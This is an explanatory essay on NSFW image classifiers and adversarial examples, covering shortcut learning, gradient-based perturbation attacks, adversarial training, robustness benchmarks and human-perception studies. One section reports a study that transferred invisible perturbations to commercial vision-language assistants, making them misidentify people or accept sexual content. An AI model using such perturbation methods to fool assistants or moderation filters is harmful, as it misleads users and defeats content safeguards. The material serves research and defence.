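# Adversarial examples and NSFW image detection: what a picture shows and what it makes viewers feel

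## Image classifiers, the NSFW label and the two things it could track

An NSFW detector is an image classifier that scores how likely an image is to be "not safe for work", which here mainly means nudity and sexual content. Like other image classifiers, it can misclassify pictures that would confuse a person only briefly. Migdał, in *Does AI have a dirty mind, too?*, shows a photograph of a hallway that looks like a nude at first glance. A person who senses that something is off looks again and recognizes the walls and floor. An ordinary classifier processes the pixels once and returns its scores without rechecking them.

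An adversarial example is an input that somebody has made or chosen so that a classifier gives it a wrong label, one that a person would not give on consideration. Many are ordinary photographs with small, deliberate changes to the pixels, but the hallway picture needed no retouching, and somebody only had to notice it. Later in the article, Migdał collects 50 such pictures and tests them on public detectors.

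### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour photograph 800 pixels wide and 600 high has three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel (one each for red, green and blue), or 1.44 million numbers in total. An image classifier is a program that takes those numbers and returns a score for each label in a set.

Krishna (2026), in a lecture at the University of Washington, asks whether one could write such a program as a normal software function. This seems hard, and Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives one reason: when the camera moves, every pixel changes, even though the cat is the same. Nobody can list the conditions under which 1.44 million numbers show a cat, let alone something unsuitable for work. So engineers write a program with many adjustable settings and use examples to choose their values.

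The simplest version is a linear classifier, and the Stanford slides work through one small enough to check by hand. The image has four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and the possible labels are cat, dog and ship. For each label the classifier holds four weights, one per pixel, and a constant. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is

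0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The same sum comes to 437.9 with the dog weights and about 61 with the ship weights. Dog has the highest score, so the classifier labels the picture "dog". If the picture shows a cat, these weights are bad, and training is the process of finding better ones.

Raw scores can be any size, so classifiers usually turn them into probabilities. The standard method, softmax, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. In another of the Stanford examples, the correct label scores 3.2 and two wrong ones score 5.1 and −1.7. Softmax turns these scores into 13%, 87% and nearly 0%.

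People first collect a large number of images and give each a training label, which is the answer they want the classifier to give. The program then scores an image, and a formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from that answer. With softmax, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. It is 2.04 when that probability is 13%, about 0.14 when it is 87%, and zero when it is 100%. In their review *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs. For each knob, the training program computes how much the error would grow if the knob were turned up by a tiny amount. The list of these values is the gradient. The program turns each knob slightly in the direction that lowers the error, takes another small set of images, and repeats until the average error stops falling. Engineers then test the classifier on a test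 set, which contains only images that were not used in training.

A linear classifier on raw pixels performs poorly on photographs, whatever its weights. LeCun and colleagues explain why with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks much like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may match closely. To tell the animals apart, a classifier has to respond to the small differences between them despite much larger differences in pose and background.

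Deep neural networks do this in layers. Each layer computes new features from the output of the layer below. A feature is any pattern whose presence the network can represent as a number. The first layer typically detects edges at particular angles and positions. The second detects arrangements of edges, the third may combine these into something like parts of familiar objects, and later layers respond to whole objects. Nobody designs these features by hand. Training produces them by adjusting the network's weights. The final layer computes a weighted sum much like the one for the four-pixel cat, but it uses learned features instead of pixels.

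Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. A detector with two labels, NSFW and acceptable, divides that space into two regions. The surface between them, where the two labels tie, is the decision boundary. For a linear classifier the boundary is flat, like a straight cut across a sheet of paper but in many more dimensions. For a deep network it bends and is too complex to draw. The label depends only on which side of the boundary an image falls, so two images that look alike to a person can get opposite labels if the boundary runs between them.

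### The network learns what separates the labels

The training loss compares the classifier's scores with the labels and includes no information about why each image got its label. The classifier can therefore learn any feature that brings its scores closer to the labels.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A person would go by shape, but rules based on position or on the number of white pixels fit the training images just as well, since the moons are smaller. A simple network trained on these images learns to use position. It also passes any test with images of the same kind, because position still predicts the answer. Only a test that moves the shapes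 around can show which rule the network has learned. The same problem can arise with photographs. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, grass is a good predictor of "cow" in that set, but it fails for a photograph of a cow on a beach.

Geirhos and colleagues use the term *shortcuts* for such rules, which work on familiar data and fail when conditions change. The training labels alone don't distinguish the intended rule from the unintended one, so the term shouldn't be taken to mean that the network had learned the intended rule and chose not to use it. Networks also tend to favour a simple feature that merely accompanies the right answer over a more informative one that is harder to learn, according to *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of what image models learn about the camera used to take a picture.

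If most of the explicit pictures in an NSFW detector's training set came from a few websites and most of the acceptable ones from holiday albums, large areas of skin tone would separate the two groups fairly well. Indoor lighting or a watermark might too. A detector that relied on any of these features could do well on its test set, and its builders would have little reason to suspect a problem until it flagged a picture that had the feature but no explicit content.

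### What "not safe for work" is about

For cats, at least, everyone knows what the training label should record. For NSFW it is less obvious.

The term NSFW grew out of warnings people gave each other. VICE reports a rumour that in 1998 a woman on a Snopes.com forum asked other users to censor themselves in case British schoolchildren were reading, and that members began to write NFBSK, "not for British school kids", in place of rude material. "Not safe for work" was in use a few years later. Both phrases refer to who might see the material or where they might see it, without naming any body part.

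Merriam-Webster defines *NSFW* material as unsuitable for viewing in most workplaces, while Oxford Learner's Dictionaries defines it as material that people may find offensive. The first definition depends on place and the second on reaction, but both concern the consequences for the person who opens the link and anyone else who sees the screen. The same painted nude, for example, is routine on a museum curator's screen but awkward on a bank teller's.

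A detector that receives only pixels has no information about the chair or the bank, so its builder must choose something about the picture for people to label. There are two serious candidates.

The first thing an NSFW label could track is depicted content, meaning the objects, bodies, acts and setting a picture shows. Hive's *Visual Moderation*, the label guide for a commercial detector, defines its labels this way. For example, it counts kissing as clean unless tongue is visible. Even a frame from a pornographic film is clean under Hive's definitions if nothing sexual is visible in it. With definitions like these, two labellers have some hope of agreeing on a label, whatever either of them thinks of the picture.

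The label could also track the evoked response, which is what a viewer feels on seeing the picture. This is closer to what the dictionaries describe but much harder to determine, because it depends on more than the picture. In The MIT Press Reader's *The Trouble With NSFW*, an interview about their book on the label, the media scholars Susanna Paasonen, Kylie Jarrett and Ben Light discuss a man's photograph of his own penis. The same photograph may strike one recipient as gross and offensive but amuse, puzzle or arouse another, and it may arrive unexpectedly or during a flirtation. The scholars object to the NSFW tag because it ignores such differences and groups all sexual images together as risky.

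They also discuss Illma Gore's painting of a nude Donald Trump, which Facebook removed even though the painting concealed the genitals. They think offended users had probably reported it, but it is unclear whether the nudity or the politics offended them. If it was the politics, a complete list of the bare skin in the painting would not have explained the complaints.

That case fits a distinction in *EEmo-Logic* (2026), a project on predicting the emotions that images evoke. Its labelling scheme records whether a picture moves people directly, through visible things such as posture or colour, or indirectly, through the viewer's associations, general knowledge and past experience. Some pictures do both. A detector of depicted content has a fair chance of also tracking a direct response, but an indirect response depends partly on things that aren't in the picture.

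### The emotion on the face is a separate matter

The evoked response differs from the emotion of a person shown in the picture, though the two are easy to confuse. Researchers measure them with different questions.

*EmoGenie* (Xing, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a test set of computer-generated images, has separate images for evoked emotion, which the viewer feels, and expressed emotion, which the picture shows. For expressed emotion, the prompts described people with particular faces and postures, such as a young artist with glaring eyes and clenched fists. The people who labelled these pictures were told to judge the emotion on display and ignore their own reactions. For evoked emotion, the prompts described scenes. One prompt for fear asks for a long dark corridor with no visible end, and since nobody is in the corridor, any fear must be the viewer's.

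The emotion a person shows in a picture can differ from the emotion the picture causes in a viewer. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) note that a model might correctly identify sadness in a depicted person while predicting a different feeling in the viewer, and they warn against scoring the two judgments as interchangeable. In an explicit photograph, for example, a person's smile doesn't indicate how someone who glimpses the photograph on a colleague's screen will feel. A system that can read facial expressions therefore can't necessarily predict viewers' reactions, even if both tasks are called "emotion recognition".

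### Proxies

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. Exam grades, for example, are a proxy for understanding. Geirhos and colleagues imagine two history students: Alice, who wants to understand Hannibal's campaigns, and Bob, who memorized the chapter the night before. The exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had. Bob does well, and on grades alone he looks like the better historian. Teachers can use recall to measure understanding because the two usually go together, but in Bob's case they do not.

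NSFW detection involves more than one such substitution. The detector's score is a proxy for the label that a careful human labeller would give. If labellers work from a list of depicted content, their label is also a proxy for how viewers would react, at least for an operator who wants to spare viewers images they would object to. The score for the hallway photograph doesn't match the label, since a labeller would just write "hallway". The label for Gore's painting may not match viewers' reactions, since users seem to have objected to a picture that covered up what a content list would look for first. Better training images might fix the first mismatch but not the second, because a detector could reproduce its labels perfectly and still miss what people minded. Proxies also tend to get worse once people have a reason to beat them, which economists call Goodhart's law.

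Some operators care more about what an image shows than about how viewers react to it. Paasonen, Jarrett and Light say that Tumblr, the blogging platform, banned explicit content mainly to stay in the Apple and Google app stores, which do not allow it. For a company in that position, depicted content is close to being the real target, since a nude is still banned even if a viewer doesn't mind it. Whether depicted content or viewer reaction is the proxy therefore depends on what the operator wants the detector for.

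Why do classifiers misjudge pictures that become clear on a second look? Do pictures evoke responses that don't match their content often enough to matter, and in which viewers? If so, should a moderation system measure something other than content, or keep measuring content but act on it differently?

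## How small changes to an image flip a classifier's answer

Most research on adversarial examples concerns altered pictures, whereas the hallway photograph was unaltered. A researcher starts with a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and searches for a change that people would hardly notice but that makes the classifier label it wrongly. This version of the problem has an exact definition, so researchers can calculate how such changes work and measure how well defences work against them.

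Write an image as a list of numbers x, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and call its correct label y. A perturbation is a second list, δ, with one number for each pixel value. If f is the classifier, the perturbation succeeds when

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The classifier gives the wrong label even though no pixel value has changed by more than the perturbation budget, ε. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness, so researchers tend to write ε as a fraction of 255. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight levels. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label the classifier gives.

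The definition doesn't mention people. Researchers assume that any change within the budget ε doesn't change the right answer, so ε is a proxy for "too small to matter to a person". This assumption is usually safe, but it sometimes fails, which affects how to interpret the scores of the best defences.

### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, begin with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. A perturbation changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. An attacker who wants a lower score subtracts ε from every pixel value with a positive weight and adds ε to every one with a negative weight. All the terms then pull the same way, and the score falls by

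ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n,

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. The budget for a single pixel value stays the same however large the picture is, but the total shift grows with n.

Take a toy program that gives a picture a "cat" score s and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). It accepts colour photographs 224 pixels wide and 224 high, so n is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. Suppose that the average weight has a size of 0.01 and that a certain photograph scores +3, or 95% cat. The attacker moves every pixel value by a single level, so ε = 1/255. The score shifts by

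150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9,

which takes it from +3 to −2.9, or 5% cat. No person could see the difference.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each pixel's change is randomly plus or minus, most of the terms cancel and the typical shift is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than when an attacker chooses the signs deliberately. A classifier can therefore cope well with grainy photographs and still fail on noise chosen to fool it. The number of pixels matters just as much. In the four-pixel classifier from the Stanford slides, moving every pixel by one level changes the cat score by at most 2.8, while the cat and dog scores were more than 500 apart.

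Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough. Engineers build them from largely linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Near any one photograph, the network may then behave much like a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient used here gives the effect on the loss of each pixel value, not of each weight as in training. A single step along its signs is the *fast gradient sign method*:

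δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25. This is large, but people can still read the digits easily because they are almost pure black and white. A linear classifier's error rate in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, so checking for low confidence would not have revealed the attack.

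The linear account also explains *transfer*, in which an adversarial image made for one network often fools others with different designs and training sets. If networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, changing an image in a direction that fools one should also fool the others. Transfer would be less likely if each network had its own scattered blind spots. In one experiment, when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

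There is also evidence against this account. Many modern networks divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from photographs to their adversarial versions crossed many regions, more than a path in a random direction did. So the network isn't linear over the distance the attack covers. The attack works anyway, perhaps because the score only has to keep falling along the path, not fall at a constant rate.

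High-dimensional data can leave a classifier open to attack even when the data aren't images. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the rival explanations, describes an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random test points. Its decision boundary was still wrong along most of its axes, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres. Attackers search for such points, which random tests almost never include.

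### Patterns that predict the label and that people miss

This doesn't explain why an attack should push a picture towards "dog" on several networks at once. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to the training images. Suppose each image x has a label y, either +1 or −1, and let g(x) be the strength of some pattern in the image, scaled to average zero. The pattern is *useful* if y × g(x) is positive on average, because it then helps predict the label. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst δ within the budget for every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. An example would be a faint speckle that is slightly more common in photographs of dogs than of cats, since an attacker could add it to a photograph of a cat without anyone noticing.

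To find out whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of thumbnail photographs in ten classes. They picked a random new label for each training image and changed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it that label. To a person, the altered images look mislabelled, such as a cat labelled "dog". They then trained a new classifier from scratch on only these images and their new labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, where guessing would get 10%.

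A second version of the experiment rules out the possibility that a little visible information about the new class had leaked into the pictures. In this version, every image of one class got the same wrong label, so anything visible consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still got 43.7% of the ordinary photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training. It can only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that really do go with dogs, cats and ships.

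On this account, the classifier hasn't malfunctioned. Non-robust features resemble the shortcuts described earlier, except that they work on any ordinary photograph and fail only when somebody tampers with them. The account also explains why adversarial examples made for one network can fool others, since the patterns are in the data and every network trained on similar data can learn them.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested how many adversarial examples exploit non-robust features, which are patterns in the data, and how many exploit a quirk of one network. They attacked one network and gave the altered images to four others with the same design but different random starting weights. An attack that changed a pattern in the data should also move the other four networks' scores. When the attacks could make only small changes, a sizeable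 share of the successful ones hardly moved those scores. The paper calls these cases *adversarial bugs*. When larger changes were allowed, most attacks used non-robust features.

The bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial images designed not to transfer, then randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured them. The attacked network returned to the correct label for about 86% of them, whereas ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label about 95% of the time after the same changes. Both kinds of weakness seem to be real, and Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for kinds other than the one they described. But a second part of their evidence now looks weaker. They had built a training set meant to contain only the features that a well-defended classifier used, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a robust network. Crawford and colleagues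 repeated this with a budget of 8/255 and found that the supposedly clean images still contained non-robust features. Their network got 2.0% of attacked images right, against 61.6% for one trained directly on attacks.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small pieces of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and that these pieces predict the label well and are easy to alter.

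A newer explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap. Each overlap is small and does no harm on normal images. But an attacker can nudge many overlapping features at once, and the small effects add up to a large change in one feature that matters, just as small pixel changes added up in the cat scorer. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, built toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units. More overlap generally made the networks easier to attack, and training them against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could measure overlap only indirectly and could not change it, so the evidence that overlap causes the weakness still comes only from toy networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*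 (2025) concludes, more modestly, that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

### Texture, and labels that fit badly

The hallway photograph contains no perturbation, but texture may explain the classifier's answer. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) describes an experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues gave pictures the outline of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat", while convolutional networks, which build up their features from small patches of the image, mostly answered "elephant". Brendel and Bethge showed that a network restricted to small patches, with no access to the overall shape, can still classify photographs accurately.

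Hoak and colleagues studied whether texture also explains mistakes on unaltered photographs. They ran images of textures, with no objects in them, through classifiers to learn which textures go with which labels. The classifiers gave more than 25,000 of these images an object label with over 96% confidence. The researchers then examined *natural adversarial examples*, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers confidently mislabel. Over 90% contained a texture other than the usual one for the true label.

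That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Hoak and colleagues identified the texture in a photograph by comparing the classifier's scores for the photograph with its scores for pure textures. A photograph that the classifier mistakes for a honeycomb will therefore tend to count as having a honeycomb texture, even if it shows something else. They did check the method against ten people, using ordinary test photographs. The people agreed with it more than 90% of the time on "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% of the time on "cobwebbed". Reliance on texture is a plausible reason for a classifier to mistake a smooth, skin-coloured wall for skin, but it does much less to explain why changing every pixel by one level would make the classifier label a cat as something else.

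Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, blame the labels for this instability. Any classifier must have decision boundaries, and an arbitrarily small change can move an image across a nearby one. Training labels make this worse. A photograph may show both a cat and a dog while its label names only one, and a flat picture leaves out much of what distinguishes objects, such as their size. People's classifications can also be unstable, as with pictures of dogs that look like muffins.

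All of this is true, but it proves only that some unstable images must exist. It doesn't explain why a clear photograph of a pig is so close to a network's boundary between "pig" and "airliner", when for people it is nowhere near that boundary. Turnbull and Čevora also argue that higher resolution should help, since a smaller share of all possible images then lies close to a boundary. That calculation applies to an image picked at random, whereas an attacker starts from a particular photograph and chooses the direction of the change. Turnbull and Čevora's point about labels matters more for NSFW detection than for pigs, because people disagree about where the NSFW boundary should be.

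### Training against the worst case

If attacks succeed because training never penalizes non-robust features, one remedy is to penalize them. Ordinary training lowers the loss on images as they are. *Adversarial training* lowers the loss on the worst version of each image within the budget:

min over θ of the average, over all (x, y), of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem and the minimum outside is the defender's, which is why this is a *minimax* problem. For each batch of images, the training program first perturbs the images to raise the loss, usually in several small steps, and pulls back any pixel value that has moved too far. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, with their correct labels. A pattern that the first step can reverse no longer helps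 the network in the second.

Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from images altered by one-step attacks. Its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on images with random noise instead, the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%. This may be because random noise barely changes the classifier's score, which leaves training little to correct.

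But they tested this network with the same kind of attack that they had trained it on, and a stronger attack might have fooled it more often. Many later defences had this weakness. Some merely made the gradient useless to an attacker, a problem known as *gradient masking*. Attacks that follow the gradient then miss the adversarial examples that still exist, but attacks that work without gradients may find them. Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and used it to retest more than 50 defended classifiers. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, most were more than 10 percentage points less robust than their designers had reported. Undefended classifiers do far worse. Nearly all of those in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) fell below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, although the same study cites criticism that some of AutoAttack's changes to images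 are easy to detect.

Adversarial training has held up better under this kind of testing than most defences, but it takes a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that each round of training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as usual. One of the paper's networks needed 300 million computer-generated images just to sort thumbnails into ten classes.

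Defending a classifier against these changes also makes it worse at ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 defended classifiers on RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard, with undefended ones. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of photograph, the defended classifiers were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the same designs with normal training. The loss could be quite different for a detector with only two labels. Still, if users mostly upload unaltered pictures, the defence would make the detector less accurate on most uploads while helping with only a few.

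### How the best defences compare with people

Bunzel's figures, published in July 2026, give the highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still gets right under AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Test and budget | Most robust classifier, attacked images | Same classifier, unaltered images | Best undefended classifier, unaltered images |
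|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The top three defences on the leaderboard date from 2024, and there are no later entries. Researchers may have done better since without submitting their results. The best listed defence still appears to fail on a quarter of attacked thumbnails, even though the changes to them are supposed to be trivial.

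Small changes to an image can also affect what people see in it. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images. Three members of the team then labeled those 2,629 images. Assuming they would also have correctly labeled every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set was about 90%, compared with 73.7% for the network. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer fitted their original labels. In some, the attack had removed any recognizable object, and in others it had produced a fairly clear picture of a different one.

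Without those 727 images, the network scores 79.5%, still well below the people's score of about 96%. Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attacker had aimed the images at the network rather than at them. But the result shows that a budget of 8/255 is too generous for pictures this small, and that 100% is the wrong target. Bartoldson and colleagues also projected how robustness grows with computing power. They estimated that current methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to match people on CIFAR-10, which would take 25,000 high-end chips roughly 3,000 years.

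Even a classifier that withstood every small perturbation might not sort pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The majority's choice predicted another person's answer about 86% of the time, while each classifier predicted it about half the time, no better than chance.

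The coin-toss result follows partly from the experiment's design. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so whenever one matched a person the other did not, and their agreement with people had to average 50%. The experiment also showed that none of the four was clearly ahead, and that such pictures could be found even though people had so little trouble with them. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Protection against small changes seems to bring a classifier somewhat closer to human judgement, but the classifier still gets many pictures wrong that people find easy.

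### Whether tiny perturbations matter outside the laboratory

Critics have long questioned whether this research matters in practice. Attackers don't need invisible changes to fool a machine. They can put a sticker on a road sign to make a machine misread it, and they can often confuse a classifier by submitting an unusual picture. And if a classifier calls a panda a gibbon, anyone who looks at the picture will notice the mistake.

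*Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that adversarial examples matter even if no attacker uses them. Builders may think they have trained a program to recognize birds when it has learned a different category that overlaps with birds on normal photographs but also includes many obvious non-birds. This is a good reason to study adversarial examples, though it doesn't make them a threat.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, argue that the threat has become real because of how people now use vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Users of the social network X can ask its assistant, Grok, whether a photograph is genuine, and shoppers ask ChatGPT to compare products. They assume that the answer is about the picture on their screen. An attacker can perturb an image so that the user sees one picture while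 the model fluently and confidently describes another. It matters that the change is invisible, because a visible one would warn the user. Training the model to be truthful or to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, since its answer may be accurate and appropriate for the picture it describes.

Such an attack can make a model respond to a headline about an unnamed dead billionaire as if it were a photograph of Elon Musk, so that the model answers "Elon Musk" when asked who it is. But it can't make a model with access to current news report that Musk died today, because no picture would make that the right answer.

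Zhang and colleagues tested six models publicly available in spring 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and xAI's Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make a model misidentify a person or accept sexual content, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the model and the task. The perturbation budget was generally 8/255. The researchers couldn't see the internal workings of the commercial models, so they developed their attacks on public models and transferred them, using techniques about ten years old. A more determined attacker could presumably do better. The high rate of transfer also suggests that these different models share many weaknesses, as the theory of non-robust features would predict. The tests don't cover models released since, but they leave little doubt that the problem persists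 beyond the small classifiers in which researchers first found it.

The reply is most convincing where somebody relies on the model's answer, as with a fact-check. In content moderation, by contrast, someone trying to get an explicit picture past a filter wants viewers to see exactly what it shows, so the change can be visible as long as the picture is still worth looking at. The critics' point about cruder methods still applies here, and robustness to changes of 8/255 gives an operator protection against only a small part of what uploaders might try.

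## What people see at first glance and after a second look

People can misread the hallway photograph too, but only for a moment. Perhaps a person's first impression is much like a classifier's answer, and people do better only because they look again. If so, pictures made to fool classifiers should also fool people at first glance, but not after a second look. Researchers have tested both predictions, and the results fit them only roughly.

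### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used ten image networks to make adversarial photographs and showed them to 38 people. They gave the networks an extra layer that blurred the picture away from its centre, as the eye does, to keep the attack from relying on details that nobody could see. Each photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns then replaced it in quick succession to limit further processing in the brain. The viewer had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

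The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 levels out of 255. This is enough to notice, but people with no time limit could generally still tell what the photograph showed. As a control, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them, which keeps the amount of noise the same but breaks its alignment with the picture. The attacks worked between 57% and 89% of the time on two networks that had not been used to make the images. The upside-down versions changed fewer than 1.5% of those networks' answers.

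People also made more mistakes on the attacked photographs than on the clean or upside-down ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of people. The error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher on the attacked photographs than on the upside-down versions.

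Noise could cause such mistakes just by hiding features such as a cat's ears, so Elsayed and colleagues ran another version in which neither button was right. In a cat-or-dog session, participants might see an aeroplane with a perturbation aimed at "dog". If the perturbation had no effect on people, they would press "dog" half the time. They pressed the targeted button significantly more often than that, whether the choice was between cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

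Quick answers matched the perturbation more often than slow ones. The researchers suggest that people may have answered faster when the perturbation had made them more confident. One would also expect this pattern if people formed a quick first impression and corrected it later.

A longer look clearly helped with one picture of a spider. Of the six people who briefly saw the attacked version, four called it a snake, while 13 people who looked at it for longer in a later survey were more accurate.

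### With no time limit

More viewing time doesn't always remove the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test on 50 people recruited online, who could look for as long as they liked. They misclassified 13.5% of the attacked photographs and 8.9% of the control ones. This gap of 4.6 points is within the range found for brief viewing, although different people took part in the two tests. Some of the noise may cover details that distinguish a cat from a dog, and looking longer can't recover them.

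The researchers then tried much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels, and a more sensitive test. They made two altered copies of a photograph, such as one of a vase of flowers, so that a network would label one copy "cat" and the other "truck". Both copies stayed on the screen until the viewer answered the question "Which image is more cat-like?" Neither copy looks anything like a cat, and Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Google DeepMind's account of the work.

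In three experiments of this kind, each with just under 400 people, more than half the time viewers chose the copy that the network would favour. On average, they did so 3 to 5 percentage points above 50% in one experiment and 5 to 7 points above in the other two. In the vase experiment, viewers made the predicted choice on 52% of trials with a change of only two levels. A network not used to make the images made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time.

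General distortion can't explain this result, because people's preference between the same two images depended on whether they were asked about cats or trucks. Perturbations made with attention-based networks, which compare distant parts of an image directly, swayed people more than those made with convolutional networks. The attention-based perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects, and the network that produced them relied somewhat more on shape. People seem to respond faintly to some of the same patterns that fool classifiers, even when they can look for as long as they want.

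But a slight preference between two nearly identical vases is very different from seeing a cat. The experiment makes people choose when the obvious content of the pictures doesn't help them, so a weak influence can show up. When people had to classify a single image, they made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 levels. The perturbation may still have influenced them after a second look, but it had little effect on what they said the picture showed. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that similar changes might make a politician's photograph seem more trustworthy, though they didn't test this.

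### Guessing the machine's mistake

A person who recognizes the vase may still see why a machine would call it something else. Zhou and Firestone tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), which reports eight online experiments with 1,800 people and no time limit. In most of the experiments, people saw an image that a network had misclassified and tried to guess the network's answer.

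Many of the images were abstract patterns that networks label as objects with high confidence. One was a round golden blob that a network labeled a "bagel". When people chose between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. Other experiments used patterns like television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and 3D models of objects with a misleading surface texture.

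Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. By that measure, agreement looks overwhelming. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated how often people agreed on average, which makes agreement look weaker.

| Images and task | People above chance, in Zhou and Firestone | Average agreement, in Dujmović and colleagues | Agreement by chance |
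|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns, "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, match a label to one of eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine possible answers | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
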